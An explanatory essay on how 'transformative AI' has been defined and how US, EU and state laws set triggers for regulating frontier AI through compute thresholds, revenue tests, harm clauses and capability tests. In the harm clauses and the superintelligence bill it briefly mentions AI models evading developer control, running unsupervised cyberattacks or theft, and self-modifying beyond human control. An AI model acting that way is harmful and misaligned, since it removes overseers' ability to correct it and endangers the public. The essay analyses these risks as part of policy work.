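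SB 976 concerns posts by other users, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that writes its own answers, even one that a teenager uses for hours and that adapts to what she tells it. China's rules, written months before ChatGPT existed, do cover generated content, and Chinese companies have registered their chatbots' algorithms under the same system as their video feeds.

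## What exactly is transformative AI, and has it arrived?

Legislators can look at existing products when drafting rules for facial recognition, autonomous weapons or social media feeds. Transformative AI is harder to identify because the term describes how much AI changes the world rather than what it does. In his 2016 text for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky compared that change to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this comparison left a lot of room for judgement, so he added a longer definition that AI can meet in any of three ways.

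### Karnofsky's three alternatives

Under the first alternative, AI qualifies if it could do all the work human scientists would need to do, without their help, to develop another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition. Suppose AI could have taken fusion power from the first idea to a working reactor on its own, and historians later named cheap fusion as the main cause of an economic transformation. The AI would qualify even if human physicists had worked alongside it.

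Under the second definition, AI qualifies if it can do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages that year. It must do this work unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Fixing the year keeps the standard the same as people change jobs. Office work usually pays more than farm work, so a system that could do only desk work might pass the wage test long before it passed the jobs test.

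The third covers "surveillance, autonomous weapons, or other AI-centric technology" that becomes advanced enough to drive the transition. People who divide AI policy into near-term and long-term issues usually treat these technologies as near-term, as Brundage did with automated surveillance. Karnofsky's definition can include them because it depends on the size of a technology's effect, not on the kind of technology. A camera system that catches shoplifters is not transformative, but a more advanced version might be if it let governments make organised opposition permanently impossible.

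Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other. A government could build AI able to do most jobs and then forbid anyone to use it, which would satisfy the longer definition without causing any transition. Conversely, AI that always needed a few people to choose its research questions would fail the science test but might still speed up research enough to transform the economy. He expected anything meeting the longer definition would "quite likely" meet the shorter one too.

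Karnofsky then estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. A 2014 survey of leading researchers was consistent with his estimate, but he suspected that most of them had answered without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with three technical advisers who were also his friends, including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. The advisers had been listing the main unsolved problems in AI, and the list didn't look especially long. He admitted that readers who hadn't heard these conversations had limited reason to be convinced.

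### How large is an industrial revolution?

Many readers took the definition to mean something much smaller than Karnofsky intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), his colleague Muehlhauser blamed this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a more modest change. To show the difference, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, in areas such as health, economic welfare, energy use and political freedom. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. It was also larger than the change after the second industrial revolution, which brought electricity and the internal combustion engine, so AI could matter as much as electricity and still fall well short of being transformative.

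Others use the term for changes on the scale of electricity. To reduce the confusion, *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposed separate levels of transformation, two at first and three in a later version.

| Level | Size of the change | Historical comparison | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly in one field | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Drone swarms, or widespread AI surveillance |
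| Transformative | Practically irreversible across most of life and society | Electricity | Language models as the normal way of working with machines |
| Radically transformative | Also extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do most economically relevant tasks |

Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" to mean the third level here, not the second. A minister who promises to prepare for "transformative AI" could therefore mean either level, and the two would require quite different preparations.

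All three levels require change that is practically irreversible, but irreversibility alone doesn't make a change important. The QWERTY keyboard has been locked in for well over a century, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out, and few people would call it transformative. A change's level depends mostly on its breadth and magnitude. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place surveillance and autonomous weapons at the narrow level, though they accept that surveillance could have much wider effects if it produced lasting authoritarian rule.

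### Definitions based on work and growth

Transformative AI is easier to measure when it is defined economically. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defined it as AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. This is stricter than Karnofsky's second alternative in one respect, because AI must actually replace people, not just be able to.

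*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) looks at whether production still needs human thought. While it does, AI is a tool that raises output, but the limited supply of human thought restricts growth however good the AI becomes. Once production no longer needs human thought, the main limit on growth is physical capital, such as machines and buildings. An economy can build more of these much faster than it can raise and train more people, so growth would probably accelerate.

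A regulator could also ignore the mechanism and watch only the economic growth rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts of how AI will affect that rate. At a constant annual growth rate *g*, an economy doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 2.07% | 34 years |
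| Trend plus a modest boost from AI, based on the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates | 2.19% | 32 years |
| Growth rises steadily until 2045, then stays level | 18% | 4.2 years |
| Intelligence explosion, as forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | 30% | 2.6 years |

The last two rows describe growth that is clearly out of the ordinary. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with steam engines, electricity and computers.

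But the gains from a new technology can be slow to show up in growth figures. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve", in which companies that adopt a general-purpose technology first spend heavily on reorganising themselves. Statistics mostly don't count that spending as investment, so the measured gains appear only later.

Growth figures could also miss the worst outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, has said his main forecast is 5% growth a year until everybody suddenly dies. A legal definition of transformative AI based on growth alone would never cover the AI in his forecast.

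### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are both defined by ability. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of AI tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In principle, a laboratory could test a system for either one before releasing it.

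Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be mostly less restrictive than these terms. He thought that any AGI would probably meet his test on jobs, but that AI that excelled in only a few fields could also be transformative. Three imaginary cases show how AI could fit one term but not another.

| Case | AGI? | Superintelligence? | Transformative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons software that can do nothing else, but permanently overturns the balance of power between states | No | No | Yes, if the change is large enough |
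| A machine that learns any skill as well as a person but costs $1 million an hour to run | Yes | No | Not on the jobs test, because it costs too much |
| A cheap system that outperforms everyone at everything, which its developer switches off after testing | Yes | Yes | Yes on the jobs test, no on the short definition |

A law aimed only at AGI would not cover the weapons software. This was one of Karnofsky's reasons for wanting a broader term. He also thought AI could have an enormous effect in many ways, some of which wouldn't require it to reproduce all, or even most, of what a human brain does.

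### A funder can bet on it, but a court can't apply it

Open Philanthropy could act on a probability, because a 10% chance of something as large as the industrial revolution is a good reason to pay for research now. But a court has to decide whether a company breached a statute, and proof that a system was transformative may not exist until long after its release.

Historical transitions took a long time to recognise. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but English historians did not commonly speak of an "industrial revolution" until the 1880s. Karnofsky's first alternative involves the same delay, because it depends on which technology people ultimately credit. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* discusses the wider problem that regulators must choose their terms early in a technology's life, when its effects are still poorly understood. This problem is known as the Collingridge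 dilemma.

The effect also depends on things that a developer doesn't control. Two countries could buy identical surveillance software. In one, strong courts confine it to murder investigations. In the other, the ruling party uses it to find and jail every opposition organiser. The software transforms only the second country, though the developer did nothing different there. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly argue that whether mass surveillance becomes transformative depends more on politics than on technology. Even the jobs test depends partly on society. It compares the cost of AI with the cost of employing people, so a rise in wages could bring a system within the law.

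It may also be impossible to say which system caused the transition. Historians don't agree that steam power alone caused the industrial revolution, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that changes of this size have come from clusters of technologies. If five companies' models and a new generation of robots transformed the economy together, a judge could not tell from a statute on "transformative AI" which companies it had covered.

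Drafters might try to solve this by covering any system "likely to become" transformative. The regulator would then need a forecast for each system, and Karnofsky himself warned that forecasting transformative AI "may be an entirely futile exercise". *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) makes a more modest suggestion, that experts map the milestones that would probably come before transformative progress and then watch for them. That could help a government decide when to legislate, but the laws themselves need something an official can measure at the time, and most use substitutes such as training compute.

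### Can AI do a scientist's whole job?

On present evidence, transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense has not arrived. Each of his alternatives combines an ability AI must have with an effect on the world, stated or implied. By late 2026, AI's abilities had advanced much further than its effects.

| Alternative | Ability shown by late 2026 | Transition observed |
|---|---|---|
| All the work of scientists | Much of the execution of research in computing and mathematics, but not reliable choice of direction | None that people credit to a technology AI could have developed alone |
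| Most jobs or wages | Many software tasks, but not most of the work people did in 2016 | People still do most paid work |
| AI-centred technology | Targeting and face matching on a very large scale | Changes in war and policing, far smaller than the industrial revolution |

The best-known measure of ability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It gives people and models the same tasks, and judges how hard each task is by how long people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

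The trend in time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

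AI does less well on ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the agents failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

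A success rate of 46% implies a horizon of roughly two to three hours inside OpenAI, about a tenth of METR's figure. The gap looks wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates from benchmark scores to a horizon of 26.7 hours for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, but his estimates from company data are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Part of the gap may come from tasks that were impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses, but such tasks are unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. A more likely explanation is that benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which much real research lacks.

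Models seem particularly weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Those are necessary functions of a scientist, so an intern, however fast, doesn't meet Karnofsky's first alternative.

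AI has come closest in mathematics. In May an OpenAI model disproved a major conjecture about the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question about how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. This is a real discovery, and it shows that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. But mathematicians had already posed the question, and a proof is not a technology that can remake an economy. Designing a drug or a reactor also involves slow physical experiments, and solving a math problem doesn't show that AI can carry them out.

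Most of the other evidence concerns AI that helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

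Even a fully automated AI laboratory would not meet the first alternative by itself, because Karnofsky's wording requires "another technology". It would matter mainly because it could lead to systems that do other science. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how quickly that might happen. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Suppose humans supply 100 units of research effort, growing by 4% a year, and AI supplies one unit, growing tenfold each year. AI would supply nearly as much as humans after two years and about nine times as much after three.

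| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | |
| 1 | 104 | 10 | 13% |
| 2 | 108 | 100 | 83% |
| 3 | 112 | 1,000 | 434% |

AI's share grows from trivial to overwhelming in three years. The paper argues that such growth could bring a century of technical progress in less than ten years. The arithmetic is sound if AI effort can substitute for human effort, but the results on judgement suggest that it can't yet do so fully. Discovery also doesn't speed up in proportion to effort when researchers have to wait for experiments or computing time. Still, the example is a good reason not to treat a small effect today as proof that a large one is decades away.

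### Jobs, wages and growth

Nobody has tested AI on the second alternative as Karnofsky wrote it. METR's tasks are mostly software, and software developers earned only a small share of the world's wages in 2016. Roughly a quarter of the world's workers were in farming, and many others drove vehicles, built houses or looked after people. AI would need capable and affordable robots to do most of this work, so it looks much further from meeting the test on jobs than the test on wages.

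The cost condition is also unsettled. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, and OpenAI put the figure for its median researcher at $2,400 a day at list prices. Both are far more than most workers in the world earn in a day. But each sum covers many agents working at once, which may do more than one person could, so these figures are weak evidence of what it would cost to replace a single employee.

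The transition would be easier to see. If AI had already replaced people for half of all economically useful work, as the 2019 survey's definition requires, there would be either mass unemployment or an enormous movement into new jobs, and we could see it without careful statistics. Neither has happened. A fall in hiring for a few occupations would matter to the people affected and might be an early sign of something larger, but it would be far less than half of all useful work.

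No large economy is growing at close to 18% a year either. This is strong evidence that a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution has not reached the whole economy. It is much weaker evidence about what AI can do, because of the delay that the J-curve describes and because institutions may limit how fast companies can use the technology.

### Surveillance, weapons and changes already locked in

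Karnofsky's third alternative depends least on economic statistics. A government could use AI to make itself impossible to remove while its economy grew at 2% a year, and historians might reasonably call that as important as the industrial revolution.

The technologies he named are already in use on a large scale, from Maven in the war against Iran to the police cameras in Croydon. In warfare, AI may already have reached the narrow level proposed by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone. The change is hard to reverse because an army that gave up AI targeting while its rivals kept it would expect to lose. The case is weaker for British face matching, which Parliament could still restrict or ban. Neither has changed health, wealth or political freedom around the world nearly as much as the industrial revolution did in Muehlhauser's charts.

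AI's effect on society may become unavoidable before anyone can observe it. In a footnote, Muehlhauser explains that Open Philanthropy's forecast for 2036 required the impact to be more or less "locked in" by then, even if it hadn't fully happened. On that reading, the absence of a visible transition in 2026 doesn't settle whether transformative AI has arrived. If AI systems already in use turn out to have made a transition inevitable, historians could date transformative AI to 2026 or earlier, even though nobody could have proved it at the time.

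## What do laws use as a trigger for the most advanced AI?

A law meant to apply before AI becomes transformative needs a condition that a company can check before it trains or releases a model. Most legislators have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They often add a test of the developer's size and describe the harm that worries them, such as an attack that kills dozens of people.

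### Six operations per parameter per token

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The numbers that training adjusts are the model's parameters. For each token in the training data, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations each. This gives a widely used approximation:

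training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

For one with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, it is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the usual American one is 10^26. The smaller model is just below the EU threshold, and training it on 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would put it above. The larger model used nearly ten times the EU threshold but is still just below the American one.

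A company chooses its model's size and the amount of training data before training starts, so it can calculate the training compute before it has spent much money. No definition of transformative AI can be applied that early. Under California's frontier AI law, the California Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year and must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but worse on verification, because leading companies rarely publish the model and data sizes needed to calculate it.

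The formula is also easy to misapply, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count. If the larger model used a tenth of its parameters per token, its total would fall to 9.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds, although its developer could still advertise 400 billion parameters.

California adds the operations used in later fine-tuning (further training on more specialised examples) and reinforcement learning to those used in the original run. If the developer of the larger model used another 5 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, about 5% more, the total would reach 1.01 × 10^26 and the law would apply.

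### The thresholds compared

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used the figure of 10^26 to decide which companies had to report their training runs to the government. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but state laws and bills before Congress still use the higher figure.

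| Text | Test for the model | Test for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | None |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 | "Large" if revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, as introduced in July 2026 | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, "large" with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; "very large" with more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
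| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Result on a classified test of hacking ability | None, but taking part is officially voluntary |

The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which mainly means models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is an exception.

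The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold. It considers, among other things, the size and quality of the training data, the results of capability tests, and how many people use the model. It presumes that a model has a large reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. A model trained with little compute could therefore come under the stricter rules if half of Europe's hospitals relied on it, whereas no American compute threshold would cover it. The disadvantage is that the provider of a model below the threshold can't be sure the model will stay outside the stricter rules.

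California's SB 53 gives developers more certainty. It applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, so a company can have duties before its model is finished. A start-up that slightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model isn't a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations in training. All frontier developers must publish reports on their models, but only large ones must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

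New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York's legislature first passed a bill that covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power and set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The legislature and the governor then agreed on amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft circulated in June used largely the same definitions as the three states' laws.

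Both California and New York also impose duties only on model developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered auditors and companies that rent out computing power. That would have given the state a second way to learn about a large training run if the developer didn't disclose it.

### A laboratory with money but no customers

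Legislators have reason to add a revenue test, because a small company may not be able to afford auditors and lawyers. But revenue doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous a model is, and an AI laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the June draft let such a laboratory train frontier models without any obligations under the law.

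The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would apply to any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The company would have to publish reports on the model and tell the government about serious incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers, of which a LessWrong post counts roughly five, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess them continuously.

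The fix is only partial because a company must meet the revenue test as well as the spending test to fall in the large tier. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion on AI in three years has spent three times what the tier requires. If it has sold nothing, though, it needs neither a safety framework nor an audit, even though it could afford an auditor. Dropping the revenue test would be simpler and would hardly affect small firms, since the spending test already excludes them.

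The bill also covers only "foundation models", which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Software that only guides missiles or designs proteins would fall outside the bill, however much compute went into it. Biden's lower compute threshold for biological data covered some of these specialised models, but none of the American laws and bills in the table has an equivalent.

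The timing of transparency reports creates another gap, because developers owe one when they "deploy" a model, which means making it available to others. A company could keep its most capable model for its own research and publish nothing. Large developers would still have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Trahan's office, but a laboratory without revenue would not. A model that speeds up AI research may matter most during this period, before anyone outside the company can use it.

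### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Compute determines which developers the FRONTIER Act covers, but the risk they have to look for is in a separate harm clause. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

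- It gives help that isn't publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

California's clause has the same numbers and nearly the same causes, but it refers to "expert-level assistance" with weapons and leaves cyber weapons out of that item. Both texts exclude information that people can find elsewhere in substantially similar form, which reduces the difference between "expert-level" and "not publicly available." Lawyers could still argue about a model that is dangerous because it collects scattered public facts and explains them to a beginner.

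The clause is clearer than any definition of transformative AI, because courts can count deaths and estimate damage. It is also quite narrow.

| Imagined event | Within the FRONTIER Act's harm clause? |
|---|---|
| A model explains unpublished steps for making a virus, which a group uses to kill 200 people | Yes, as help with a weapon |
| An AI agent breaks into a bank without supervision and steals $1.2 billion | Yes, as a cyberattack and theft |
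| A chatbot encourages 60 users to harm themselves, in 60 separate conversations | No, because there is no single incident |
| A faulty trading model wipes $2 billion off share prices | No, because lost share value doesn't count as property damage |
| Over five years, AI replaces most office workers | No, because there is no single incident and no listed cause |
| Federal officials lawfully use a model to track every member of the opposition | No, because nobody dies and the clause excludes lawful federal activity |

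Fifty deaths is a tiny threshold compared with the scale of the industrial revolution, and many plane crashes have killed more people. The low threshold is an advantage in a safety law, because it obliges companies to prepare for accidents and attacks long before AI could kill millions. But the last two events in the table would never trigger the clause, even though they could be part of a transition as large as the one Karnofsky described.

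Leaving out job loss is easier to defend. A developer can make its model refuse to explain how to build a weapon, but it can't do much to stop its customers from needing fewer staff. Governments have other tools for that problem, including taxes, benefits and labour law.

Leaving out concentration of power is more worrying. The exclusion for lawful federal activity covers most of what the American military and intelligence agencies would do with a model, and the government has a lot of influence over what is lawful. The clause also wouldn't cover a company whose executives used a model to gain political control without violence or theft.

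The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider. It includes serious effects on fundamental rights or on "society as a whole", if they can spread at scale, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident or cause a minimum number of deaths. A regulator could plausibly apply it to a loss of political freedom, and perhaps to mass unemployment. In practice the EU has concentrated on the four risks named in the code of practice that many large developers have signed: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation lacks a close counterpart in the American clauses.

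### When could the government stop a model?

Harm clauses have more force when a finding of danger lets the government block a model. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines only as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, based on a preliminary finding, and it would last 45 days. The developer could then demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

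Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The draft used a similar test but would have required the government to show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. Given the same danger and evidence, a model could therefore stay on sale under Anthropic's draft while the case was argued, even if the other text would allow it to be taken off the market in days.

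By early December there were three newer proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. It also drops the July version's limits on state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

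Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require a developer to satisfy the regulator and get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would reverse the burden of proof in the FRONTIER Act, under which a model can go on sale unless the government finds a danger.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, so it would also cover models that a company never releases. The Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Three House members, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline of the bill in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed.

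The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, set a different kind of condition by requiring developers to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit the inputs to development and require a certain level of human oversight. As Hashim and colleagues point out, CAISI could use these powers to ban, in effect, fully automated AI research.

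A limit on the growth of AI capability is hard to enforce without an agreed measure of capability, and existing measures differ enormously. But growth rates are more stable than levels, as with METR's time horizons, so a regulator that kept to one set of tests could probably measure the pace of progress better than a model's absolute capability.

The more serious weakness is delay, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would apply almost at once. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, to 32 times their present length.

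A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A loose definition of self-improvement, such as Schuett's, would do little harm in this bill, because a company would face no consequences if CAISI counted a borderline case as self-improvement.

### Bills that name superintelligence

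Some legislators have tried to define the feared technology itself. The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 treats AI as superintelligent if it has three features, or if someone could easily modify it to have them: it can pursue broad goals by itself for long periods, it matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and it has the potential to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

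Matching people at most tasks is a much weaker requirement than Bostrom's, and the senators' wording is closer to AGI with an added danger. A system must meet every condition, so one that outperformed every human scientist but could not alter itself would not qualify. The self-modification condition also concerns potential, so someone would have to make a forecast, as with "transformative AI".

The vagueness of "superintelligence" causes limited problems in this bill because the testing duties apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company could tell whether it was covered without deciding whether its system was superintelligent. Superintelligence is one of the possibilities that the Department of Energy would study.

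Senator Bernie Sanders wants to prohibit superintelligence, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). To obey such a ban, a developer would need to know before training whether the resulting model will be superintelligent. Neither the compute formula nor any existing test can predict this, so a workable ban would probably need to prohibit something measurable, such as training runs above a certain size.

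In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Stanciuc found no timetable at that point for a vote on any of the Senate's AI bills.

### A classified test for hacking

While Congress was debating triggers based on compute, the White House issued an order that bases its trigger on a model's hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a category called the "covered frontier model" but did not define it or give a number. The order directs agencies to develop a classified way to measure how good models are at hacking and to set the level at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach that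 level.

Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. So the public knows what kind of ability matters and who decides, but not how capable a model has to be to be covered.

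Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger than operation counts do. The order would cover a small model that could break into power stations, but not a huge one that was useless at hacking. However, it measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not be a covered frontier model.

Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to know whether the law covers them. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, but it can't work out the answer for itself, as it can with the 10^26 threshold. Secrecy is partly justified, since publishing the test might help foreign hackers and would let companies train their models to score just under the line. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly that the NSA both sets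 the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres check the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, so their checks would improve the process without making the test public.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the agencies could draw the criteria too narrowly, and 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks.

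On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which cast doubt on how voluntary the system was. Export law mainly governs who receives a technology, and the Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A company that serves the public online can't easily check every customer's nationality, which may be why Americans lost access too. Anthropic restored access to the models on 1 July.

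The Congressional Research Service describes the affected model as one "showing advanced cyber capabilities", so the government seems to have had the same concern as in the order. But the agencies still had seven weeks left to develop the test, so no finished standard existed. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the government over military uses of Claude. That motive is unproven. The complaint about arbitrariness is stronger because, whatever the motive, Anthropic had no published threshold to check before the release.

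OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the two cases confirmed that the order had set up an involuntary licensing system. Two cases in one month are limited evidence of a system, but a developer planning a release would be unwise to assume it can ignore the government's view.

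The latest instruction from the White House also depends on the term "frontier developer". According to Hashim and colleagues, a body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. In California, a company can tell whether it is a frontier developer by counting the operations used to train its models, but Executive Order 14409 doesn't define the term. A laboratory whose largest model took 9.6 × 10^25 operations would therefore know that it was outside California's law, but not whether the White House's instruction applied to it.

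## Do these triggers catch the right models and companies?

A trigger based on training compute rests on the assumption that the most capable models took the most computing power to train. California, New York, Illinois and the July version of the FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of 10^26 operations. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. The models below the threshold included some that had advanced the frontier, and many took "considerably less".

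These American texts count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so Kaplan's disclosure would matter much less if his figure left out the later stages. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified on X that the figure includes them. A forum user's account of a social media post is weak evidence on a point that decides whether a law applies, so a regulator should ask Anthropic directly.

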